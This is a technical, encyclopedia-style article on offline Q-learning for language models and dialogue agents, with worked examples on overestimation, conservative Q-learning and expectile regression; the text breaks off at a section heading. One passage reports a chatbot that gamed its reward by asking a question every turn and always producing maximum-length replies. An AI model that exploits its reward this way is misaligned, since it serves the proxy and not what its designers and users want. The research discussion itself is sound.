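# Offline Q-learning for language generation and multi-turn language agents

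## Text generation as a decision problem learned from logged conversations

Offline Q-learning for language generation is a family of methods for training a language model to pursue a goal, such as closing a sale or settling a support request, using stored conversations and their rewards. An ordinary language model predicts which text is likely to come next. Offline Q-learning also predicts how much reward each possible continuation will lead to, and makes the model more likely to choose those with high predicted reward.

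The methods come from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the learner tries out its current policy, observes the result and adjusts. In offline learning, the learner cannot run such trials. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the offline problem as using only a fixed dataset to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Researchers call the policy that produced the dataset the behavior policy. In dialogue, this is the policy of the people or programs whose side of the conversation the model is to take over.

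### Tokens or whole utterances as actions

Reinforcement learning needs a task in the form of a decision process, with states, actions, rewards and a rule for how one state leads to the next. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) casts dialogue in this form one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The state is the context, which contains every token so far from both speakers, and the action is the next token. While the model is composing its own utterance, each transition just adds the chosen token to the end of the context. A special token ends the turn, and the other party then replies. That reply is the random part of the process, because the model does not control it and it may depend on things the text does not show, such as the other speaker's mood. In all the tasks Snell and colleagues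 study, the model receives reward only at the end of a turn.

In some tasks, an episode consists of a single utterance. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, train models to suggest replies for customer-service agents to send. Each episode starts from the conversation so far and ends with the suggested reply, which earns a reward for being close in meaning to what the human agent wrote. Because the episode ends before anyone answers, its only randomness comes from the model's own choices.

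The alternative is to treat a whole utterance as one action. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes two nested decision processes. The high-level process chooses complete utterances, and the low-level process builds each utterance token by token. For a web shopping agent, a full search query is a high-level action and each token in it is a low-level action.

Whether an action is a single token or a whole utterance affects learning. Sodhi and colleagues put the vocabulary of GPT-type models at around 50,000 tokens, all of which a network can score in a single pass. There are roughly 10 to the power 47 ten-token utterances, too many for any method to score them all. Choosing one token at a time avoids that search but makes the episode longer, so a reward at the end of a long conversation must propagate back through every token before it. Zhou and colleagues report that on one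 of their tasks, token-level Q-learning took more than ten days to converge, while fine-tuning on successful conversations took less than a day.

### Why learn from logs

Online training in dialogue means having a partly trained model talk to real people many thousands of times. Snell and colleagues argue that this is impractically expensive, and that building a simulator realistic enough to replace those people may be infeasible for rich conversations. However, many records of past conversations already exist.

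The argument about simulators has weakened since. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of eight multi-turn text tasks, each with a simulator that makes online training practical. Three are dialogues in which a language model plays the other party, and five are text-based games such as chess and maze navigation. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that a simulated speaker may behave very differently from a human one, so the case for learning from logs remains strongest where real people's reactions matter.

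Logs are often mediocre. In the benchmark by Abdulhai and colleagues, the guesser finds the object in 31 percent of the 100,000 recorded games of Twenty Questions, and only 11 percent of the recorded walks in the maze task reach the goal. They generated these logs with small fine-tuned models on both sides of the dialogue games and deliberately weakened players in the text games, so the figures don't show how good a typical company's logs are. Quality also depends on the reward. The human dialogues about images that Snell and colleagues used were close to optimal for their original purpose, but became poor examples once the reward penalized yes-or-no questions.

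### Values worked out by hand

One example is a guessing game with four possible objects: a sparrow, a trout, an oak and a rose. The player has three questions, and the last must name an object. Naming the right one earns 1 point. The player may also use a question to ask for a hint, which loses half a point. The log contains two games, and the object is the trout in both.

In game A, the player opens well by asking whether it is an animal (yes), but wastes the next question by asking whether it is alive, which the first answer already implied. With one question left, the player has to guess between sparrow and trout, says sparrow, and scores 0. In game B, the player takes a score penalty for a hint that it is an animal, which a question would have revealed without one. The player then asks the right question, whether it lives in water (yes), and names the trout, for a total of 0.5.

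Three quantities describe how good these choices were. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward after taking action a in context s and then following a given policy. The state value, V(s), is the expected future reward from context s before the next action is chosen, so it equals the average of the Q-values over the policy's own choices. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than that average. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by Sergey Levine and colleagues explains that these quantities matter because it is easy to recover a near-optimal policy from an accurate value function.

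Future rewards usually count for slightly less than immediate ones, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. Snell and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and apply it at each token, so a reward 100 tokens away is multiplied by about 0.37. Sodhi and colleagues, whose episodes are short, use no discount, and the guessing game does not need one either.

The simplest way to estimate a Q-value is the Monte Carlo return, the total reward observed in the rest of the logged game. The free opening question in game A led to 0 points, so its estimate is 0, while the hint's estimate is 0.5. For the second question, the estimate is 0 for asking whether the object is alive and 1 for asking about water. A player who always picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore open with the hint, ask about water and score 0.5. The free opening question has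 a low estimate because of a mistake the player made later in game A.

A Bellman backup avoids this by looking only one step ahead. It sets the target for a Q-value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next context:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ V(s′)

where r is the reward and s′ the context that follows. In both games the player stands in the same position after the opening, knowing that the object is an animal and having two questions left. Call this position the midpoint. From there one player went on to earn 0 and the other 1, so the midpoint's average value is 0.5. The free question costs nothing and leads to the midpoint: 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The hint leads to the same place at a cost: −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The ranking of the two openings has reversed.

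Q-learning values the next context by its best action instead of its average one. The midpoint is then worth 1, the free question 1 and the hint 0.5.

| Choice | Monte Carlo return | Backup with the average next value | Backup with the best next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: ask whether it is an animal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opening: buy a hint | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint: ask whether it is alive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
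| Midpoint: ask whether it lives in water | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A player who follows the backed-up values asks the free question from game A and then the water question from game B, and scores 1. The best logged score is 0.5 and the average is 0.25. Combining good parts of different mediocre games in this way is called stitching. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, it requires an algorithm to learn from good actions in games that failed and avoid the bad actions in games that succeeded.

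In practice, a neural network called the critic predicts the values, and training moves its predictions toward the targets. When the targets are Bellman backups, this is temporal-difference (TD) learning. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook identifies its distinctive feature as updating estimates partly from other learned estimates, without waiting for the final outcome. A Monte Carlo target comes entirely from the record, but it reflects all the luck of one game. The 0 for the wasted question in game A, for example, was bad luck, since a blind pick between two animals succeeds half the time. A TD target contains less of that luck but more of the critic's own errors, which later backups can pass along. These errors are most dangerous for text that the log does not contain.

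The same arithmetic applies at the token level, with more steps. The water question at the midpoint begins with "Does" and the wasted one with "Is", so the first token decides between them. The critic therefore has to give "Does" a value near 1 before the rest of the question is generated. That value starts at the final guess and moves back one token with each round of backups.

### What simpler methods can do

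Behavior cloning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the log. It does not use the reward, and at best it performs as well as the behavior policy, which averages 0.25 points in the guessing game.

Filtered behavior cloning fine-tunes on only the highest-scoring trajectories. Here it keeps game B, learns to buy the hint, and scores 0.5. The method is easy to run, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *Decision Transformer* that with plentiful data it could match or beat dedicated offline algorithms on simulated robot tasks. They also noted that finding the right fraction of the data to keep required testing the resulting policies in the environment. Sodhi and colleagues point out that training raises the probability of good tokens, but with the bad examples removed, nothing lowers the probability of bad tokens.

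The decision transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues, trains on all the logged data. It learns to predict each action from the history and the return-to-go, which is the reward still to come in that trajectory. At test time the user sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. With a target of 0.5 in the guessing game, the model repeats the moves of game B, but a target of 1 falls outside its training data because no logged game began with a return-to-go of 1.

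In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out when such conditioning finds the best policy. The log must contain trajectories with the requested return. The environment must also be nearly deterministic, because conditioning on a high return selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every logged episode with a return of exactly 1 used the second action, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 will always choose that action and average 0.1. A conversation partner's replies regularly introduce this kind of luck, and filtered behavior cloning is vulnerable to it too.

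One-step methods estimate the Q-values of the behavior policy and use them to improve on that policy once, without evaluating the improved policy. The estimates may come from Monte Carlo returns, as in the baseline of Abdulhai and colleagues, or from backups that use the average next value, as in the baseline of Snell and colleagues. With only two logged games, averaged backups find the winning line and Monte Carlo returns do not. Given many games in which the midpoint player chose at random, the two estimates would agree.

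A one-step method cannot account for its own improvement. Suppose the logs also include a third game, in which the player declines to play and takes a consolation prize of 0.6. The averaged backup still values asking the free question at 0.5, because half the players who reached the midpoint wasted their next turn, so a one-step method chooses the prize. Repeated backups that use the best next value raise the free question's value to 1, so the resulting policy keeps playing. Snell and colleagues base their case for Q-learning on situations like this, where reaching the best outcome means passing through a context in which most logged speakers did badly.

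Outside language, early evidence favored a single step of policy improvement. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared one-step, multi-step and fully iterative versions of the same algorithm on simulated robots. On logs from a half-trained hopping robot, the one-step version scored 83, while the other two scored 53 and 54. On logs of random movement by a running robot, the iterative version did better, scoring 16 to the one-step version's 7. They recommend repeated improvement when the log is large and covers many different actions, and a single step when the behavior policy is fairly good but narrow. Logged human conversation often seems to fit the second description.

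### Stitching when no two conversations are alike

The hand calculation treated the midpoint as the same context in both games, but the transcripts differ at that point. One contains a question about animals and a yes, and the other contains a request for a hint and its answer. If the context is the full token history, conversations that diverge never reach the same context again, so the possible histories form a tree. After any number of backups, a table of values indexed by exact history would still give the free question 0 and the hint 0.5, because the only recorded continuation of game A's opening is the rest of game A.

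Sodhi and colleagues argue that Q-learning and return conditioning should perform comparably on a tree, where there is nothing to stitch, and they hypothesize that generating dialogue responses is a problem of this type. Their task is to generate a single reply with no partner answering, so the tree structure is clear. In longer exchanges, a critic built on a language model may still assign similar values to differently worded histories that amount to the same situation, and any stitching in text has to come from that generalization.

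Conditioning on history can also hurt performance. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues built a navigation task in which some recorded paths led from the start to a junction and others from the junction region to the goal. A return-conditioned model that used only the current position did almost as well as the methods based on backups. The decision transformer failed completely because its input included the path so far, and every recorded path with that beginning continued past the junction.

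## Why learned values overrate text outside the data, and how conservatism penalties lower them

A critic that scores tokens assigns a value to every token in the vocabulary at every point in a conversation. The log records the consequences of only the token the speaker chose, so the network extrapolates the other values from other contexts. Q-learning then takes the highest value across the vocabulary as its estimate of the context's value, and that maximum may belong to an out-of-distribution action, meaning a token that the log does not contain in that context.

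At the midpoint of the guessing game, the logged players began their next question with "Does" or "Is". The correct value for "Does" is 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the critic gives 1.8 to "Seven", a word nobody used there. The backup takes the highest value at the midpoint, so the target for the free opening question becomes 1.8, and the error about an unseen word spreads to a question that is in the log. A player learning online would eventually try "Seven" and score nothing, and training would then lower its value. In offline training the error remains because the log contains no game in which someone tried "Seven" there.

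### How small errors grow

The errors can be much smaller than this and still do harm. Suppose all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel on average, but the largest is about 4.2, and taking the maximum selects it. With only eight actions, the largest would be about 1.4.

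These errors accumulate through backups. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives 100 tokens later, the discount factor is 0.99, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. The correct value at the start is 0.37. Each backup adds about 0.042 and passes on most of what the later ones added. After 100 tokens the excess is about 2.6, so the critic predicts roughly 3 even though the maximum possible return is 1. This example is close to a worst case, because most tokens are bad in any given context and one network's errors are partly correlated. However, the errors on unseen tokens could be larger than the 0.01 assumed here.

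According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Thrun and Schwartz found in 1993 that if learning inflates Q-values by γc, where γ is the discount factor, Q-learning fails to find the best policy once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). If reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, the action one step earlier should be worth γ, but its inflated estimate is γ + γc. When that sum exceeds 1, putting off the goal looks better than reaching it. At γ = 0.99, a c of just over 0.01 is enough. With 50,000 equally good tokens, errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0024 would produce that much inflation.

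Overestimation also occurs when the learner can explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN, a system that learned Atari video games by combining Q-learning with a deep network, substantially overestimated values in some games. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) explains that this bias can be useful online because it draws the learner toward actions with uncertain values, and trying those actions makes the estimates more accurate. Offline, the bias still draws the policy toward the actions the data covers least, but the learner cannot try them to correct its estimates.

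Offline learning adds a second kind of error, which comes from actions missing from the data. More data reduces noise in the estimates, but no amount of data about "Does" and "Is" can determine the value of "Seven". *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error and notes that estimates may be arbitrarily poor where the data contains no corresponding transitions. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) consider the problem much worse in dialogue when the action is a whole utterance, because a critic trained only on logged replies is unlikely to score arbitrary strings accurately.

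The error is limited during training because each backup goes from one context in the log to the next, so only the next action can be unfamiliar. But when the model generates text, one odd token puts it in a context that isn't in the log, and the critic has to extrapolate for everything that follows.

### The critic as a proxy

Overestimation is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Here the measure is the critic's prediction of future reward. This prediction is fairly accurate on logged text because the critic is trained to fit the rewards there. Choosing the option with the highest prediction favors options whose reward the critic overestimates. The error grows with the number of options, so it is larger with 50,000 options than with eight.

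The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and a better critic does not fix a bad reward. Early dialogue experiments by Jaques and colleagues show both a flawed reward and inflated values for unseen text in a single chatbot. They trained it by plain Q-learning on logged chats between people and bots, with rewards for cheerful replies from the user, laughter, long conversations and asking questions. The model asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Questions did earn reward, so this behavior exploited the reward rather than errors in the critic. The model also produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?", which do not resemble anything in the logs and fit the pattern of inflated values for unseen text. The methods in the rest of this section address only the inflated values.

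### Target networks and second critics

Two standard remedies come from online Q-learning. The first is the target network, a separate copy of the critic that supplies the values for the backups. Without it, every update to the critic would immediately change the targets it is trained to match. In DQN, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the copy stays fixed for a set number of updates and then takes on the critic's current parameters. For their language models, Snell and colleagues instead move the copy 0.5 percent of the way toward the current critic at each update, so it takes over a hundred updates for most of an error to reach the targets. This steadies training, but the maximum still selects the highest error in the copy.

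The second remedy is to add another critic, as in double Q-learning, where one critic selects the action and the other estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second critic is as likely to underrate the selected action as to overrate it, and the upward bias disappears. Double DQN avoids training a second critic by using the current network to select the action and the target network to evaluate it. Since the target network is an older copy of the current one, the two share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

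*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced clipped double Q-learning, a more cautious rule that uses the lower of two critics' estimates as the target. The lower estimate falls further below the true value when the estimates are noisy, so the rule also favors actions whose values are estimated more reliably. Snell and colleagues use the rule with two value heads, small networks that read the output of the same transformer.

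Taking the lower of two critics' estimates does not remove enough overestimation when the vocabulary is large. With 50,000 equally good tokens and two independent critics, it reduces the largest error from 4.2 standard deviations to about 2.7. Reducing it to around zero would take some 16 independent critics, and two heads on one transformer are far from independent. Training with cautious targets can also settle on wrong values. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that in a simple model with approximation errors, both double and clipped double Q-learning have several approximate fixed points, which are sets of values that further training leaves roughly unchanged.

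Offline tests support the doubt that critics' errors are independent. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared predicted and actual returns on three logs from a simulated hopping robot. The minimum of two critics' predictions exceeded the actual return by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. With 20 critics, the excess still ranged from about 2,500 to 885,000. Critics that learn from the same log have the same gaps in their data, so they can all be wrong about the same actions.

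### Staying close to a language model

Language offers a resource that robot control usually lacks, a pre-trained model that already assigns a low probability to implausible text. Jaques and colleagues built this into the reward. Their method, KL-control, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the learned policy π and a pre-trained language model p. At the token level, the reward becomes

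r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

where c sets how much the original reward r counts. A token to which the language model gives a probability of one in a million costs 13.8 points, while one with a probability of one half costs 0.7. The last term rewards variety, which matters because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

A variant called Ψ-learning also replaces the maximum in the backup, setting the value of the next context to the logarithm of the sum of exp Ψ over all tokens. Ψ plays the role of the Q-value and already contains log p, so each token counts in proportion to its probability under the language model. In the earlier example of 50,000 equally good and equally likely tokens, errors with a standard deviation of 1 inflate the value by 0.5 instead of 4.2. Large errors can still inflate it substantially, even on unlikely tokens. For example, an error of 20 on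 a single one-in-a-million token raises the value of the context by about 6.

Jaques and colleagues also wanted the conservative estimates of clipped double Q-learning, but their critic started from a pre-trained language model, and it was unclear how to get two independent critics that way. They instead ran the target network several times with dropout, which randomly switches off different parts of the network each time, and used the lowest estimate.

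Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested these ideas in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, using about 45,000 logged exchanges and a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. They had 80 people talk to the trained bots and rate them on five seven-point scales. They also measured how much positive sentiment, laughter and similar reactions each bot drew from people, relative to the average bot.

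| Model | Total rating | Reward drawn from people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Plain Q-learning with dropout minimum | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 | 0.25 |

KL-control clearly improved on the other Q-learning methods. The dropout minimum had no reliable effect. It raised the total slightly in this study, but in the 2019 study it lowered the total slightly, from 11.91 to 11.07. Every bot trained by reinforcement learning scored below the language model that had no such training, even though the KL-control bots drew more of the reactions that the reward counted. The trained bots also repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, because the log was small, the bots concentrated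 on a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. They also acknowledge that their rewards do not capture everything that makes a conversation good.

Batch-constrained Q-learning also relies on the language model. It draws several candidate tokens from the model and picks the one with the highest Q-value, so implausible tokens should rarely be available. Yet its bot had the lowest fluency score of all, 1.49 out of 7. According to the 2019 study, the language model limited the candidates but did not correct the critic. As the critic drifted, its values for ordinary language became unrealistic, and the bot chose badly among reasonable options. A discrete version of the method beat earlier algorithms on logs of Atari games, which have few actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which introduced that version, also reports that the strongest algorithms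 had stable value estimates.

Snell and colleagues later tried Ψ-learning on GPT-2, a small transformer language model, and found that it was highly unstable and often produced incomprehensible output. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped. They also object that the method must query a separate language model throughout training, so that model's errors affect the value estimates.

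### A cross-entropy loss on Q-values

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, needs no separate model during training. It adds a conservatism penalty to the critic's loss, a term that lowers the Q-values of actions absent from the data. For a logged token a in context s, the loss is

(r + γ max Q̄(s′, b) − Q(s, a))² + α [log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum and the sum run over every token b in the vocabulary, Q̄ is the target network, and α is the penalty weight. The first part is the standard error between the critic's value and its Bellman target. The second part uses the logarithm of the sum as a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value in the context, so minimizing the loss lowers the Q-values of tokens that have high ones and raises the Q-value of the logged token.

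Kumar and colleagues arrived at this form in stages. Their simplest penalty only lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution. This prevents overestimation but makes the values too low. On the three hopping-robot logs, the predictions fell 23 to 157 points below the actual returns. The researchers therefore added the term that raises the Q-values of logged actions. For the lowering term, they chose the distribution that maximizes the average current Q-value plus a bonus for spreading weight over many actions. That distribution is the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Substituting it into the loss produces the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. The finished version underestimated the returns by 7 to 43 points.

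For discrete tokens, the expression in square brackets equals −log softmax(Q)(a), the negative logarithm of the probability that the logged token would have if the Q-values were a language model's raw scores. This is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary next-token training minimizes. Snell and colleagues note that the penalty takes no more computation than that standard loss, because the critic already computes a value for every token. Robot movements form a continuous range, so Kumar and colleagues had to estimate the sum from sampled actions. Whole utterances are discrete but too numerous to list. When Snell and colleagues applied a similar penalty to utterances, generating five alternatives for each logged one took more than 30 hours.

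### What the penalty adds to the values

The effect on the critic is easiest to work out for a single context, with a table that can store any value for each token. Let p(a) be the share of logged speakers who chose token a there, and y(a) the Bellman target, held fixed. The average loss is

L = Σ p(a) (Q(a) − y(a))² + α [log Σ exp Q(b) − Σ p(a) Q(a)]

and its derivative with respect to the value of one token is

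2 p(a) (Q(a) − y(a)) + α (softmax(Q)(a) − p(a))

For a token that appears in the log, setting this to zero and dividing by 2p(a) gives

Q(a) = y(a) − (α/2) (softmax(Q)(a)/p(a) − 1)

Kumar and colleagues halve the squared error in their loss, so their version has α in place of α/2.

For a token that does not appear, p(a) is zero and the derivative reduces to α softmax(Q)(a). This is always positive, so gradient descent lowers the value at every step and no finite value is stable. The most inflated values fall fastest because they have the largest softmax shares, and the decrease slows as they fall. In a table, the decline is roughly logarithmic in the number of updates. In a neural network, training eventually ends, and what the network learns in other contexts may raise the value again.

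For logged tokens, the correction depends on how the softmax share compares with the share in the data. If a token's softmax share is larger than its frequency, the penalty lowers its value, and if it is smaller, the penalty raises it. Consider a larger log of the guessing game in which nine out of ten players at the midpoint waste their question by starting with "Is", and one in ten starts with "Does" and goes on to win. Once the unseen tokens have fallen far enough to ignore, solving the equation gives these values:

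| Penalty weight α | "Does" (10 percent of players, target 1) | "Is" (90 percent of players, target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| 10 | −1.47 | 0.27 |

The ranking reverses when α exceeds 0.45. As α grows, the difference between the two Q-values approaches the difference between the tokens' log frequencies. The softmax of the Q-values approaches the behavior policy, so the critic approaches a language model of the logged data. At moderate values of α, the Q-values reflect both how much reward a token leads to and how often people chose it. A method that later adds these Q-values to a language model's log-probabilities therefore counts the frequencies twice.

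Backups carry this distortion to earlier contexts, as they do overestimation. When α is 1, the best value at the midpoint is 0.15, so the target for the free opening question drops from 1 to 0.15. A heavy penalty therefore does the most harm where Q-learning can help most, in contexts where most logged speakers did badly and the good choice is rare.

The table leaves out an early phase of training in which the penalty can inflate values. While unseen tokens still hold most of the softmax probability, each logged token's share is well below its frequency in the data, and the penalty raises its value by up to α/2. For one logged token to match the combined share of 50,000 unseen ones, its Q-value has to be about 11 higher than theirs, which is a wide gap when the largest possible reward is 1.

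### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the value their critic predicts for a policy is no higher than the policy's true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's own choices in each context, and individual Q-values can still be too high, as the 0.15 for the wasted question shows. The central step is short. Suppose the penalty pushes down actions in proportion to the probabilities π(a) of the policy under evaluation. Averaged over that policy, the total correction is proportional to

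Σ π(a) (π(a)/p(a) − 1) = Σ (π(a) − p(a))²/p(a)

which is never negative, and is zero only if the policy matches the data. Each backup can therefore only lower the estimate relative to an unpenalized one. The weight α must also be large enough to offset luck in the log, such as a rare good reply that happens to appear too often. The weight this requires shrinks as the number of visits to each context grows.

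The proof assumes that every action has a positive frequency in every logged context. This fails almost everywhere in text, because most conversation histories occur only once, so one token has a frequency of 1 and all others 0. With a tabular Q-function, the values of unseen tokens would then keep falling, the correction to the logged token's value would shrink to zero, and the policy would copy the log. For the penalty to have a more useful effect, the network must treat similar contexts alike, as it must for stitching, so that the frequencies it learns resemble the behavior policy's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear models and to a simplified account of neural network training, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

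A further theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behavior policy minus a margin. This margin grows with the square root of the number of actions, which is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000. One of its terms also grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. With factors this large, the guarantee is very weak for token-level dialogue.

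The theorem also shows how the method relates to KL-control. Maximizing the conservative values is equivalent to maximizing the return in the logged data minus a penalty for departing from the behavior policy. This penalty enters through the reward in KL-control and through the critic's loss in conservative Q-learning. The two methods also measure the departure differently. The sum above is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a token with zero frequency, whereas KL-control's penalty stays finite because it is measured against a language model, which gives every token some probability.

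### Choosing the penalty weight

If α is too small, values for unseen tokens stay inflated long enough for the backups to spread them. If α is too large, the critic mostly measures how common a token is. The right range depends on the scale of the rewards. In the guessing game, the ranking reverses at α = 0.45, and multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise that threshold to 4.5.

The best α also depends on the amount of data. Consistent with the theory, Kumar and colleagues set α to 4 when training on 1 percent of a large Atari log and to 1 when training on 10 percent. Conservative Q-learning helped most when data was scarce. On the game Q*bert, it scored about 14,000 with 1 percent of the log, while the two offline baselines scored under 400. With 10 percent, it still led on three of the five games but lost to at least one baseline on each of the other two. For robot tasks, they adjusted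 α automatically, raising it when the bracketed term in the loss exceeded a chosen limit and lowering it toward zero otherwise. On a set of difficult maze tasks, this worked far better than a fixed weight.

Later work has tried to reduce the pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps a conservative critic but replaces the one-step backup with one that uses several steps of a logged trajectory. This brings the learned values closer to those of the behavior policy, so the method stays near the data with less underestimation. The resulting policy provably does at least as well as the behavior policy, and the method consistently beat one-step methods on D4RL, a standard offline benchmark made up largely of simulated robot tasks. Longer backups could help in conversation because the maximum has fewer chances to introduce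 errors between the reward and the first token. But, as with Monte Carlo returns, though to a lesser degree, a later mistake can lower the value of a good opening.

The evidence for token-level conservative Q-learning on its own is discouraging. Snell and colleagues tested it on their image dialogues with the yes-or-no penalty, where scores closer to zero are better. They tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best score was −7.32, compared with −7.48 for filtered behavior cloning and −5.91 for a one-step method. Conservative Q-learning was also the most sensitive to its settings of the methods compared. In early experiments, they found that choosing tokens by penalized values alone required careful tuning of the penalty weight α, while almost any small α below 1 worked when the values were combined with a fine-tuned language model. The penalty matters less in that case because the language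 model already gives implausible tokens a low probability.

Even with the penalty, this method takes a maximum over the vocabulary at every backup, so an unseen token can still set the target if the penalty has not yet lowered its value. Expectile regression avoids this maximum by estimating the best value from logged tokens alone.

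## Expectile regression: estimating the best logged action without searching for it

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced a method that trains a state-value function, V, alongside the Q-function. For each context, V predicts a value near the highest Q-value among the logged actions, so training never has to search the vocabulary for a maximum.

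Implicit Q-learning, as they call it, relies on expectile regression. Ordinary least squares predicts the mean, because errors of equal size cost the same in both directions. Expectile regression charges more for errors in one direction:

L_τ(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

Here u is the observed value minus the prediction, 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss is τu² when the prediction is too low and (1 − τ)u² when it is too high. The τ-expectile is the prediction with the lowest average loss. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean. At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the fitted prediction moves above the mean.

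### How far the expectile moves

Suppose that 90 percent of the logged actions in some context are worth 0 and 10 percent are worth 10. The average cost is lowest where the weighted errors on the two sides balance, a condition that *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) gives as an equivalent definition of the expectile. For a prediction m, the balance is

τ × 0.1 × (10 − m) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × m

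The solution is an ordinary average in which each good action counts τ/(1 − τ) times. At τ = 0.9, each good action counts nine times. There are nine bad actions for every good one, so the two groups have equal weight and the expectile is 5.

| τ | Times each good action counts | Expectile if 10 percent of actions are good | Expectile if 1 percent are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
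| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.2 | 5 |

The expectile depends on how common the good action is, whereas a true maximum would be 10 in every case. In the guessing game, where one player in ten at the midpoint asks about water and wins, V at the midpoint is 0.5 when τ is 0.9. A player who could take a consolation prize of 0.6 instead of playing would still take it, and would prefer the free opening question only if τ exceeded about 0.93.

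The shortfall also compounds over successive choices. If winning 10 points takes three such one-in-ten choices in a row, the estimated value at the start is 0.01 with plain averages, 1.25 at τ = 0.9 and 7.7 at τ = 0.99.

### Two losses and a limit

Implicit Q-learning minimizes two losses, each averaged over the logged steps:

loss for V: L_τ(Q̄(s, a) − V(s))

loss for Q: (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

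The first loss evaluates Q̄, the lower of two target critics' estimates, only at the logged action. The second loss gets the next context's value from V, which takes no action as input. So if the network assigns 1.8 to the unseen word "Seven" at the midpoint, that number never enters a training target.

Training alternates between the two losses. Fitting V moves each context's value toward that of its better logged actions, and fitting Q carries this value back to the preceding action. At τ = 0.5, V is an average, so the method estimates the behavior policy's own values. Snell and colleagues built their one-step baseline by running their own method with τ = 0.5.

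As τ approaches 1, Kostrikov and colleagues prove, V(s) approaches

max Q*(s, a), over actions a that the behavior policy might take in s

where Q* is the value of acting as well as possible from then on, again using only such actions. The proof rests on properties of expectiles that *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) also sets out: they never fall as τ rises, and they never leave the range of the data. V therefore rises with τ but cannot pass the best value available within the data, and for bounded values the expectile converges to the largest one.

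The theorem applies to exact expectiles of exact values. A larger τ makes it harder to fit a neural network to a finite log, so Kostrikov and colleagues tune τ, using 0.9 for robot mazes and 0.7 for robot locomotion.

Once the values are trained, a separate step turns them into a policy. Kostrikov and colleagues fit the policy by supervised learning, again using only logged actions, and weight each action by exp(β(Q − V)), where β sets how strongly the advantage, Q − V, affects the weight. At the midpoint with τ = 0.9, "Does" has an advantage of 0.5 and "Is" has one of −0.5. The share of "Does" rises from 10 to 69 percent with β = 3, and to almost 100 percent with β = 10.

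### Separating skill from luck

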